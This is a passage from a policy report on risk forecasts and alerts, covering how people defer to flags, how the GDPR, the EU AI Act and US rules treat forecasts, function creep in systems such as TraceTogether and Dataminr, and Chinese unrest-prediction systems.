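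Ignoring the flags protected participants from the biased model, but the same habit could make a good model less useful. The unbiased model's flags had little effect on non-experts (odds ratio 1.18, not statistically significant) and some effect on clinicians (odds ratio 1.57). Participants may have ignored the biased model because it flagged so many calls that it seemed unreasonable. If so, they might not notice bias in a model that raised flags at a normal rate.

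The study took place online, with invented callers and no consequences. Participants had no manager checking their choices and no queue of other calls. Each saw only eight cases, so the study doesn't show what happens after months of using a system that is usually right. The summaries also stated the men's race openly, which may have made participants more wary of their own prejudices.

### How a bare score can still change a decision

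In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) found that a risk score can influence decisions even when it comes without a recommendation. They asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials deciding whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans. The scores improved participants' predictions, but they also changed how much weight participants gave to risk.

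In the pretrial cases, people who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious, and the amount of aid fell by 8.3%. Both decisions also involve considerations that a risk score doesn't measure, such as a defendant's liberty or how much a family needs the money.

For example, an official might normally lend to anyone whose chance of default seems below 30%. When shown a precise score, the same official might become uneasy at 25%. The official would then refuse applicants between the two figures, even though the government had never decided to tighten its policy.

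The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Adam and colleagues tested whether people copied the model's suggestion, and Green and Chen tested how people balanced risk against other goals. Someone can feel free to disagree with a score and still focus mostly on risk after seeing it. Green and Chen's participants were laypeople in a simulation, so professionals with experience of those other goals might be less affected by the score.

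Evidence from police work suggests that a simple flag can have serious consequences. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems*, a December 2025 review, describes research by Kane and colleagues on mental health flags in police records. People with a flag were significantly more likely to face charges and spent longer in custody than people without one. The flag may have influenced officers, but people with flags may also have already been in more serious trouble, or have had to wait in custody for a medical assessment.

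### When an alert works as an instruction

A forecast leaves a decision open when the user has several reasonable options and information the forecaster lacked. It also matters whether the user can disagree with the forecast without getting into trouble. USAID's staff could combine FEWS NET's data on Sudan with what they knew about aircraft and access. A police dispatcher with two buttons has much less freedom. If the rule is to send officers to violent callers, a red "violence" flag determines whether the dispatcher sends them.

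Some organisations formally assign an action to each level of risk. SSVC does this openly by using instructions as its categories for software flaws. Adam and colleagues point out that some courts convert defendants' risk scores into recommendations about release. The judge then receives advice, even though the model's developers can truthfully describe the score as a forecast.

An alert can also gain this force without a written rule. The UN's declaration of famine in Somalia described conditions there and did not oblige any donor to pay. Yet donors doubled their contributions within a month, after giving much less in response to months of warnings. The declaration and the news coverage had made it politically damaging to do nothing. The red areas on FEWS NET's maps concerned the same people but did not have this effect.

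How people respond to a forecast therefore depends a lot on which choice they expect to have to justify. A donor official in early 2011 would have had to justify spending money on a famine that might not happen, so waiting was safer for the official. A dispatcher who ignores a red flag and sends a nurse to a man with a knife will have to justify that decision, but a dispatcher who follows the flag can blame the system. Under that pressure, people may treat even a weak forecast as an order. Adam and colleagues' volunteers did not face it, so dispatchers in a real control room may feel less free to ignore flags.

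An organisation can test whether its staff treat an alert as an instruction by giving them past cases, some with the alert's colour hidden and others with it changed. If their decisions follow the colour even when the rest of the file supports a different decision, they are treating the alert as an instruction. Counting how often staff follow alerts isn't enough to show this, because responding every time may be sensible when a response takes little time or money.

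## When does the law treat a forecast as a decision?

When staff treat an alert as an instruction, they can also change its producer's legal position. Many legal duties apply only to automated decisions or to software that strongly influences a decision, so a developer can avoid them by calling its system "advisory". In December 2023 the EU's highest court limited this defence by ruling that a probability can itself count as a decision if other people rely on it heavily enough.

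### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some data she believed was wrong.

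SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The developer of almost any advisory-only system could make that argument.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

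In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produced a credit score, even though a bank sent the loan refusal. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The score also affected people significantly, because a German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

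The judges were worried about a loophole that could leave OQ unable to get an explanation of the score from either SCHUFA or the bank. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have made a decision and so would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain its refusal but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

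Credit scoring can continue after the ruling, since national law can authorise it. But the German court doubted that German law did so properly, because it regulated how companies used scores but not how they produced them.

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks used it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, while another interviews them all and lends to 40, the score is a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. The judges did not specify how often users must follow a score before it counts as a decision. A forecaster's duties can therefore depend on what its customers do, which it may not know, and labelling a score "for information only" offers little protection.

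### What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

How the EU's AI Act treats a system depends more on what its developer intends it for than on how people use it. The Act's main duties, such as managing risks and allowing for human oversight, apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". Most of these are intended for uses on a list that covers eight areas, including law enforcement, migration and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a developer cannot take a system off the list just by requiring a person to approve its output.

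There is an exception for minor tasks. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out in full, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from past decisions, for a person to review
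- prepare for an assessment

Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify as performing a procedural task. Ranking the documents by usefulness goes beyond that, and evaluating a particular applicant goes beyond preparation.

The exception never covers profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A listed system that gives named people risk scores is therefore high-risk, even if officials can ignore the scores.

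The Commission's examples about wildfires come close to the distinction between a forecast and a recommendation:

| System | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Models how a fire could spread, with no link to sending crews | Not on the list |
| Interprets fire risk in advance to help commanders decide where to place crews | On the list but exempt, because people evaluate and confirm the priorities |
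| Forecasts the fire and clearly recommends where staff should go, or sends them automatically | High-risk |

But a system can be high-risk without recommending action, and recommending action does not always make it high-risk. The Commission does not count a system that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests ways to reduce the danger as high-risk, because the system does not decide where to send emergency services. Software that marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. Both the violence flags and the recommendations in Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment would probably be high-risk, although participants responded very differently to the two.

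### Bans, exclusions and dates

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans some predictions of crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers predictions that a particular person will offend if they are based solely on profiling or a personality assessment. The law firm Freshfields explains that police can still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. They can also use forecasts of where crime will happen, unless the location data are used to profile a person. A system that qualifies for the exception in Article 6(3) is still subject to the ban, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

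The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If police and an intelligence service share a system for a use the Act lists as high-risk, the developer has to meet the high-risk rules, but the intelligence service has no duties as a user. A European intelligence service could therefore run its own version of EMBERS entirely outside the Act.

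Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on some predictions of individual crime | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as policing | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
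| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A police force that buys a risk-scoring system in 2026 could therefore use it until August 2030 without the high-risk rules applying, provided the design stayed the same and the system was not banned.

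The Commission's guidelines are also only a draft. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the final version was due by the end of 2026 and that the draft is not binding, though it will probably influence national regulators.

Developers who use the exception in Article 6(3) must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Developers of systems not on the list don't have to do either, so the public may never learn that a police force uses a particular forecast of unrest.

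### The American tests

In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal, material, binding or significant effects. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists effects on civil rights, privacy and access to housing, credit and jobs. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* adds safety, which an earlier version of the rules treated as a separate category.

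"A principal basis" seems to require less influence than the "determining role" in the SCHUFA ruling, but more than "materially influencing" a decision under the AI Act. Suppose an official reviews 100 applications for housing aid and a risk score changes the result in 10 close cases. The score did not determine most of the decisions and may not have been a principal basis for them, but it did materially influence some. An agency could also evade the American wording by listing five reasons for each decision and claiming that none was the main one, even if its staff nearly always followed the score.

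The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applies a very different test to software that advises doctors. The law exempts this software from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) summarises. One is that the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) ties this condition to decisions about "an individual patient".

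Software can therefore recommend a treatment and still escape regulation if it gives reasons the doctor can check. The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it will not enforce the rules against software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation rather than several options. But National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a doctor can review the advice.

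The FDA's test comes closer than the others to assessing whether the user can make an informed decision to disagree, but it can't ensure that a doctor who could check the reasons will do so.

### Three forecasts under each test

The table applies these tests to three invented forecasts. One gives a 30% chance of a violent protest in a district next week. Another predicts 2,000 flu admissions in a region. The third gives a named person a score of 8 out of 10 for involvement in gun violence.

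| Test | Protest in a district | Flu in a region | Score for a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the score largely determines what happens to the person |
| AI Act ban | Not covered | Not covered | Banned if it predicts offending from profiling alone |
| AI Act high-risk list | Not covered, unless it directs emergency services | Not covered | High-risk if police use it |
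| US "principal basis" | Possibly covered, if a federal agency restricts a protest mainly because of it | Possibly covered, if a federal agency allocates care mainly because of it | Covered if a federal agency acts against the person mainly because of it |
| FDA review of reasons | Not medical | Not about one patient | Not medical, but a patient's risk score could be covered |

The Commission gives an example very similar to the protest forecast. A police system rates the terrorist threat in a district as low, moderate or substantial, based on intelligence reports, recent incidents and political developments. It is not high-risk, because it rates the district as a whole and not particular people. By the same reasoning, a forecast of a 30% chance of a violent protest would not be high-risk either.

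The developer of the protest forecast would still have to follow data protection law when collecting people's tweets, but residents would have no right under Article 22 to an explanation of the 30% probability. Adding recommendations could change the forecast's status, because the high-risk list includes systems that decide where to send emergency services, including the police. A system that told commanders where to send officers might be high-risk, while one that gave them only the probability would not be. A system that helped police investigate crimes by flagging individual protesters as possible extremists would also be high-risk, because that is profiling.

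The flu forecast is even further from the EU's rules. The Commission excludes from them software that estimates how long patients will take to heal so that a hospital can manage its beds, even though those estimates concern individual patients. The American test could cover more uses because it depends on a decision's effects. If the CDC only publishes a forecast, the forecast is not the basis for any particular decision about care. If a federal agency used the forecast as its main reason for sending ventilators to one state and not another, that decision could affect people's safety and access to treatment.

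Chicago's Strategic Subjects List scored named people. If a European police force used such a list to identify possible victims, it would be high-risk, and the profiling would rule out an exemption. If the force intended it to identify likely shooters, it could be banned. Lawyers could argue either way, because the ban would depend on whether having been arrested with someone who was later murdered counts as an objective fact directly linked to a crime or only as part of a profile.

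Article 22 would not apply directly to the European police, because a separate EU directive governs how they use personal data to fight crime. In the United States, M-25-21 would not have applied to Chicago's police either, because they are not a federal agency.

### Should the law cover forecasts about places?

Most of the forecasts in the earlier sections concern places, populations or software flaws, so rules written for decisions about individuals rarely apply to them. The Commission defends its short list as a way to focus on serious risks without burdening most developers.

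But a forecast can harm people without naming them, as the racial disparity in Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland suggests. A person stopped by an extra patrol has no personal score to inspect or correct. The loophole that worried the judges in the SCHUFA case also reappears, because the forecaster can say the police made the decision, and the police may not know how the model works. The SCHUFA ruling can't easily close it, since Article 22 applies only to decisions about a particular person.

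A forecast also reveals more about each resident when it covers a smaller area. A forecast for a city of a million people reveals very little about any one of them, while one for a building with 40 residents is almost a judgement about each. Under the Commission's approach, a system that uses no personal data to evaluate individuals does not count as profiling, however small the area. A developer could therefore shrink the area, increasing the effect on each resident, without making the system high-risk.

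The main argument against wider rules is that they could delay or discourage useful warnings. Forecasts of flu and famine are also about places, and often come from small teams that can't afford much legal work. The main problem with Somalia's famine warnings in 2011 was that they went unheeded. Rights designed for individuals would also work badly for populations. If each of a district's 50,000 residents had the right to stop a flu forecast, one person's objection would deprive everyone else of the warning.

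Opponents can also argue that other laws already restrict how authorities respond to a forecast. Police need legal grounds to search someone, whatever the forecast. Such rules protect people against a single unlawful search, but much less against a lawful decision to patrol one neighbourhood every night. Without records of how the forecast influenced that decision, residents would find it hard to prove discrimination.

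The case for new rules is therefore much stronger for forecasts that guide police than for those that guide hospitals. The Commission can add uses that meet the AI Act's conditions to the high-risk list without new legislation. It could add forecasts that police use to choose where to patrol or which protests to restrict, and leave out forecasts of flu and hunger. Developers would then have to test and register those systems, but residents would not need individual rights over each forecast. A forecast of unrest used only by an intelligence service would still be exempt, because the national security exclusion applies to the whole Act.

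## Why do these systems come to do more than they were built for?

The AI Act classes a system mainly by its developer's intended use, so the rules can fail to cover later uses. Critics often call these later uses function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". That is, the system starts to do a different kind of thing, but nobody debates the change because it looks like more of the same.

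According to Koops, function creep differs from ordinary innovation because the change isn't debated. For example, it would be function creep if a health agency quietly started giving the police names from its outbreak monitor's data, but not if it announced that the monitor would also cover food poisoning and its funders and users agreed.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that the term makes reuse sound like an exception, when developers build many of these systems to be reused. That fairly describes much commercial software. But people who gave their data for one purpose can still reasonably complain if nobody told them it would be used for another.

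There are four ways a forecasting system can come to do more than it was built for. The table's example is an invented system that tells an embassy how likely a violent protest is in each district of a city.

| What widens | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | The system also forecasts flu. |
| Users and purposes | The embassy shares the forecasts with the local police. |
| Unit watched | The system scores each resident as well as each district. |
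| Function | A forecast above 50% automatically sends out riot police. |

### New subjects

EMBERS is best known for forecasting protests, but it also covered flu-like illness, rare diseases, elections and political crises. Muthiah and colleagues planned to add regions and languages. They also described benefits for people other than intelligence analysts. A government that knew a protest was coming could deal with the grievance beforehand, and companies could plan around disruption to travel and supplies.

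This breadth isn't evidence of function creep. The researchers published it, and they may have intended it from the start.

EIOS, the World Health Organization's system for spotting outbreaks in the news, has widened openly too. WHO's *Collaboration* page describes its approach as "One Health, all-hazards", meaning it covers threats to people, animals and the environment together. Ghana has used EIOS since June 2023, and the EIOS newsletter lists users there from the veterinary service, the environmental regulator and the disaster agency as well as the health service. The food and drugs regulator joined more recently. Together these users look for contaminated food and unsafe products as well as outbreaks.

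The case for this extension is strong. Many infections pass from animals to people, so a vet may see an outbreak before a doctor does. EIOS also relies on published material, and its new users do similar jobs to its earlier ones.

WHO is working with a UN technology office to add transcripts of radio broadcasts to EIOS, because many places with little internet access still have local radio. The transcripts could reveal outbreaks that EIOS would otherwise miss. But people who phone in to a radio programme about a sick child may also complain about the government, and the transcripts would include those complaints too. Whether this is a problem depends on who can search the transcripts.

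### New users for old data

Singapore's TraceTogether is an unusually well-documented example of health data reaching the police, although it did not make forecasts. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could trace the contacts of anyone with COVID-19. It stored the record encrypted on the user's own phone and deleted it after 25 days.

In *TraceTogether Programme*, a reply to Parliament on 5 June, the minister Balakrishnan (2020) promised that the data was "only used for contact tracing". The government later linked the easing of restrictions to at least 70% of the population signing up. The opposition leader Singh (2021) told Parliament that sign-ups had reportedly reached this level on 21 December 2020, up from around 50% two weeks earlier.

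Two weeks later, the government revealed that the promise was wrong. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, told Parliament on 4 January that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. They had already used it in a murder case, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, said the police could order anyone in an investigation to hand over a phone or token under a general law on criminal procedure, the CPC. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier", he said.

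The app had not changed. The police already had this power when the minister made his promise, so the purpose had always been wider than the public thought. The Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in the government had corrected the assurances for months.

Parliament passed a law on 2 February that openly allowed a previously hidden use of the data. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from the digital ministry, explains that the police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The government would have to return to Parliament to add further uses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* report.

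Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, told Parliament that only 1,155 of about 4.9 million users had asked to deregister by 30 April 2021. This doesn't show that the rest approved of the programme, because someone who no longer trusted the app could have switched it off without deregistering, and someone who wanted restrictions to end had a reason to stay.

The American company Dataminr runs a detection service that scans public social media posts and alerts customers to events that have just begun. Its first customers were hedge funds that wanted to trade on news before others heard it. News organisations, the military and police forces became customers later, according to The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* (2020).

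In 2016, after reports that police and spy agencies were using Twitter's data for surveillance, the company said that using the data to track or profile protesters was unacceptable. Twitter had invested in Dataminr and gave it access to every public tweet. Four years later, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Dataminr alerted the city's police to the protests that followed. The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020) describes several of these alerts, including one that passed on a tweet reading only "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale" and another that reported protesters sitting in a street. Dataminr's staff also kept a schedule of upcoming rallies in dozens of places, with times and starting points, though the documents the article cites don't show whether police received it.

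Dataminr denied that this was surveillance. It called its messages news alerts, and said it had sent one because protesters were blocking a junction, which a local newspaper would also have reported. The comparison is partly right, since the newspaper could have used the same words. But a police force that receives the alert can use it to disperse or arrest the protesters, which a newspaper can't do. The alert's use therefore depends on who receives it, even if the software is unchanged.

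Police can also use existing monitoring to track new causes. Police in Philadelphia have searched social media for posts opposing AI data centres, according to a police document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). Nothing links Dataminr to that work.

Even the suspicion that someone new is using data can do harm. The UN's World Food Programme keeps biometric records of people who receive its aid. According to Kornweitz, the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence agencies, to improve its logistics. It said that Palantir had no access to the personal records, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared that the Assad government would punish them for supplying data to the United States.

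### From places to named people

A source told The Intercept that Dataminr did not track protesters individually but was "tracking protests, and therefore protesters". Forecasting what will happen in a district is still technically very different from forecasting which residents will take part.

A forecast for a district can use totals, such as rainfall or the number of tweets about a strike, but a score for a person requires records matched to that person, and the matching can easily confuse two people with the same name. The best predictor of conflict in a place is usually its own recent history, but most people have no history of violence. A model therefore has to score them on other things, such as where they live, what they buy or whom they know. Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence relied on links to past homicide victims for this reason.

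The base rate also falls sharply when a system moves from forecasting events in a district to naming individuals. Suppose a district has 50,000 residents, and 100 of them turn violent at a protest. A forecast of a violent protest in the district would be correct. Now suppose a model is used to identify the 100, and it flags 80 of them and only 1% of everyone else, which is far better than most real systems could manage. The list would still include 499 peaceful people, and only 14% of the names would be right.

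The moral difference between forecasting violence in a district and listing names comes largely from what people can do with each forecast. A city that expects violence in a district can send ambulances, open talks with the organisers or change a bus route without treating any resident as a suspect. Someone who receives a list of names can offer those people help, but the obvious alternatives are to watch, question or stop them. A person on the list suffers the consequences of an error alone and may never find out why the police came.

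Some of Dataminr's staff made this move with very little technology. Four people familiar with its work told The Intercept that staff searched social media for "possible gang members" and sent what they found to police. The sources said these staff had no formal training in identifying gang members and relied on hashtags, hand signs and pictures of weapons. Some of the people they flagged seemed to be of school age. Dataminr denied that its police product identified signs of gang membership and said software alone produced 97% of its alerts. It did not give the figure for alerts to police.

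In a more recent American example, 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who stop drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes the September 2026 investigation.

### From warning to payment

Adding a trigger changes what a forecast does, even if the forecast itself stays the same. Aid agencies do this deliberately in what they call anticipatory action. They agree in advance on a threshold, a sum of money and a plan for spending it, so that the money can go out once a forecast reaches the threshold, before the disaster is at its worst.

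In July 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund released $5.2 million in this way for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. The plan had two thresholds. Agencies would get ready if a forecasting model gave a better than 50% chance of very high flow for three days in a row. They would act if Bangladesh's flood centre forecast that the river would rise at least 85 cm above the official danger level within five days. The forecasts passed both thresholds that month.

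As part of the response, the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople and colleagues, 2021) found that, compared with similar households that did not receive the money, those that did were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood and were still eating better three months later. The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the result.

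Pople and colleagues measured hunger but not deaths, so the argument that triggers save lives depends more on cases such as Somalia in 2011. A rule tied to the specific famine warning of that March could have released funds four months before the UN declared a famine, though it would not have removed the political obstacles to delivering aid.

A trigger moves human judgement to the day when people write the rule. That suits a decision such as whether to pay for food, because officials can weigh the costs calmly and no one has to risk a career on a particular forecast. But a forecast of 85 cm released millions when one of 84 cm would have released nothing, which gives forecasters who know the rule a reason to round up.

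A wrong forecast does much less harm here than in policing. If the river had stayed low, 23,000 poor households would have had an extra $53 each. If a forecast above 50% automatically sends riot police to a peaceful march, their arrival may start the violence. Letting a forecast trigger action can therefore be sensible in one field and dangerous in another.

### Why scope widens

Once somebody has paid to collect data, reusing it costs little. Carrigan (2015), in *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who thinks this makes function creep "all but irresistible". Andrejevic points out that methods for finding customers about to switch phone companies can also be used to look for terrorists.

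An organisation can add a new kind of forecast fairly easily and put off the harder work of finding out whether it is any good. EMBERS could use much of the same software for reading dates and places, whatever the subject. Testing its forecasts required a list of protests that had actually happened, and Muthiah and colleagues write that compiling this list was the most labour-intensive part of the project.

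Denmark's police DNA database shows how a system can expand when reusing it takes little effort and police are under pressure to solve a problem. Parliament set it up in 2000 for serious crimes such as murder and sexual assault. Police on the island of Bornholm faced a wave of burglaries, but the law did not let them register burglars. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes how the police found a way round this. A new technique could extract DNA from a cigarette butt or a drinks bottle, and the law allowed police to store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. They could then compare a suspected burglar's DNA with the stored traces without adding the suspect to the database.

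The method led to one man being charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft, and other districts copied it. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all its other profiles combined. Parliament changed the law in 2005 to let police register burglars and most other people charged with fairly serious crimes, approving what had been normal practice for years.

A crime or disaster that somebody might have prevented creates similar pressure. Balakrishnan defended police access to TraceTogether by arguing that it was unreasonable to put data out of reach when lives were at stake. A minister who refuses such a request may have to explain the refusal to a murder victim's family. If the minister agrees, millions of people each lose only a little privacy, so almost any single request looks reasonable. Outbreak-warning systems also grow after emergencies. The volume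 of material passing through EIOS rose tenfold in the early days of the pandemic, and WHO says it is improving the system partly to prepare for future crises.

Companies also expand because new customers bring in money. The Intercept's source said that big-city police forces were among Dataminr's largest clients and "set the agenda". The company has since moved from detecting events towards forecasting them and helping customers decide what to do. Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr launches First Alert Advanced* reports that a newer product offers "tactical predictive intelligence", and that the US Department of War has given Dataminr a five-year contract worth $318 million. In March 2026 Dataminr launched a cybersecurity service that it says goes from the first signal to "risk-prioritized action", according to SiliconANGLE's *Dataminr for Cyber Defense adds agentic AI and ThreatConnect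 integration* (2026). The company has expanded openly, announcing both products to the public.

Research funders can have the same effect because they tend to pay for new work. A team that wants another grant therefore has to promise more than another year of running the existing system.

The last cause is that many systems have no end date. They run until someone decides to close them, and their staff and customers have little reason to ask for that. Singapore's 2021 law dealt with this by requiring the government to stop collecting contact tracing data and delete it once a minister decided that contact tracing was no longer needed. The minister set the date at 5 January 2024. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that by 1 February the government had deleted all the personal contact tracing data except records from one murder case, which the police will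 keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

### Do most systems widen?

These causes make it plausible that systems take on new uses, but they don't show how often it happens. The well-known cases are probably a biased sample, because journalists have little reason to write about a system that keeps doing its original job. Suppose 20 out of 100 systems take on an important new use. If journalists cover 10 of those and two of the other 80, readers will hear about 12 systems, 10 of which took on a new use, and it will seem to them that most systems do.

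Survivorship adds to the bias. Systems that find new users are more likely to keep their funding, so those still running after 20 years will include many that expanded beyond their original purpose. Those that didn't expand may have closed, as the intelligence agencies' prediction market and Google Flu Trends did.

Other systems have lasted without changing much. FluSight still forecasts flu after more than a decade, and the fifth version of EPSS makes the same kind of forecast as the first. But companies have built automatic rules on top of EPSS, so it is used for more than forecasting even though the model itself has stayed narrow.

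Attempts to widen a system can also fail. While Danish police were extending their DNA database to burglars, European governments were trying to link their national databases so that police in one country could search the others. Seven countries signed a treaty in 2005, and the network was supposed to cover the whole EU by August 2011. Bøge and Lauritsen found that it was only partly working five years after that deadline, and that Denmark was not fully connected. Some countries had no database to link. Others recorded different parts of the DNA, which risked false matches, or had built their own software that was incompatible with other countries' systems.

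Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that surveillance spreads only when people want the new use and get the law, the technology and one another to fit it. This was easy on Bornholm and very hard across Europe, and two cases can't show which outcome is more typical. To find out, someone would have to list systems when they launch, before anyone knows which will cause a scandal, and check all of them ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this for forecasting systems.

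## What happens when governments use unrest forecasts against protesters?

Many of China's systems for forecasting unrest exist to be used against protesters, so using them that way is often not function creep. In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy, a research body under the provincial government, released a patent for detecting "potential mass incidents". Chinese officials use the term "mass incident" for protests, strikes and riots.

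According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, the system would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports to alert the police when people began to gather in an unusual way. If it missed an incident, it would review the footage and recordings to improve. This is detection rather than forecasting, but the police would still learn of a protest while it was small.

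A system that learned only from unrest it failed to predict would raise the alarm more and more readily. Its false alarms would also be hard to recognise. If officers act on a forecast and disperse a crowd outside a bank, nobody finds out whether the people were about to protest or were waiting for the bank to open.

Other Chinese institutions have filed patents for related systems, and some of these would assess individuals:

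| Applicant | Data | What the system would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern University of Political Science and Law, Chongqing | Cameras and sound sensors where citizens meet officials, plus "life observations" | Petitioners who might cause trouble |
| Guizhou Normal University | Reports on a person's personality, emotions, criminal record and family relationships | People likely to cause "social governance incidents" |
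| Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom | Locations of mobile phones | Residents' future behaviour and social risks |
| Fujian Jieyun Software | Video and audio from the authorities | Negative words and signs of a dispute |

Petitioners are people who ask the authorities to correct a wrong, often for years and without success. The Chongqing system would rate them as high-risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had been without steady work for over a year, were homeless, or had not left home for a week. Most of these are signs of poverty or distress, so the system would send police to people who mainly need help.

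The patents are only plans, and China Media Project considers it an open question whether police will ever use all of them.

### What the police have bought

Purchasing records are better evidence than patents because they show that someone has set money aside. Olcott (2026) analysed more than a dozen of these records for the Financial Times in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, China's public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing.

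Chinese companies such as Hikvision and Huawei now sell cameras and software that raise an alert when a crowd builds up, a car swerves or someone who may be suicidal lingers by a bridge. With Hikvision's latest products, police can also search recorded footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat". The town of Yaodu in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan, or about $760 per camera, for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour.

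Twelve of the tenders had budgets ranging from roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million per district. Olcott concludes that police are mostly adding AI to the existing network rather than rebuilding it. Some local governments have fallen behind on payments for the equipment they already have.

*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think-tank ASPI, describes a similar purchase in Shanghai. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the Pudong district, ordered a platform to spot illegally parked vehicles and also "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The tender did not specify what kind of gathering would set off an alarm. The platform can pass alarms up to Pudong's "City Brain", a control centre whose work ranges from tracking emergency calls to tracking waste disposal. In 2019 the centre shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

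A tender shows what officials ordered, but not whether it works. Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their systems, often to predict risks or dispatch officers. ASPI warns that both officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do.

By 2018, police in Hunan province had a working system that tracked people through hotel check-ins, trains and flights, and warned officers when someone "high-risk" arrived in their area. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) reproduces screenshots of it from a police handbook. An overview screen counted ethnic minorities alongside former convicts and drug addicts. Officers apparently needed only a login, not a court order, to look someone up.

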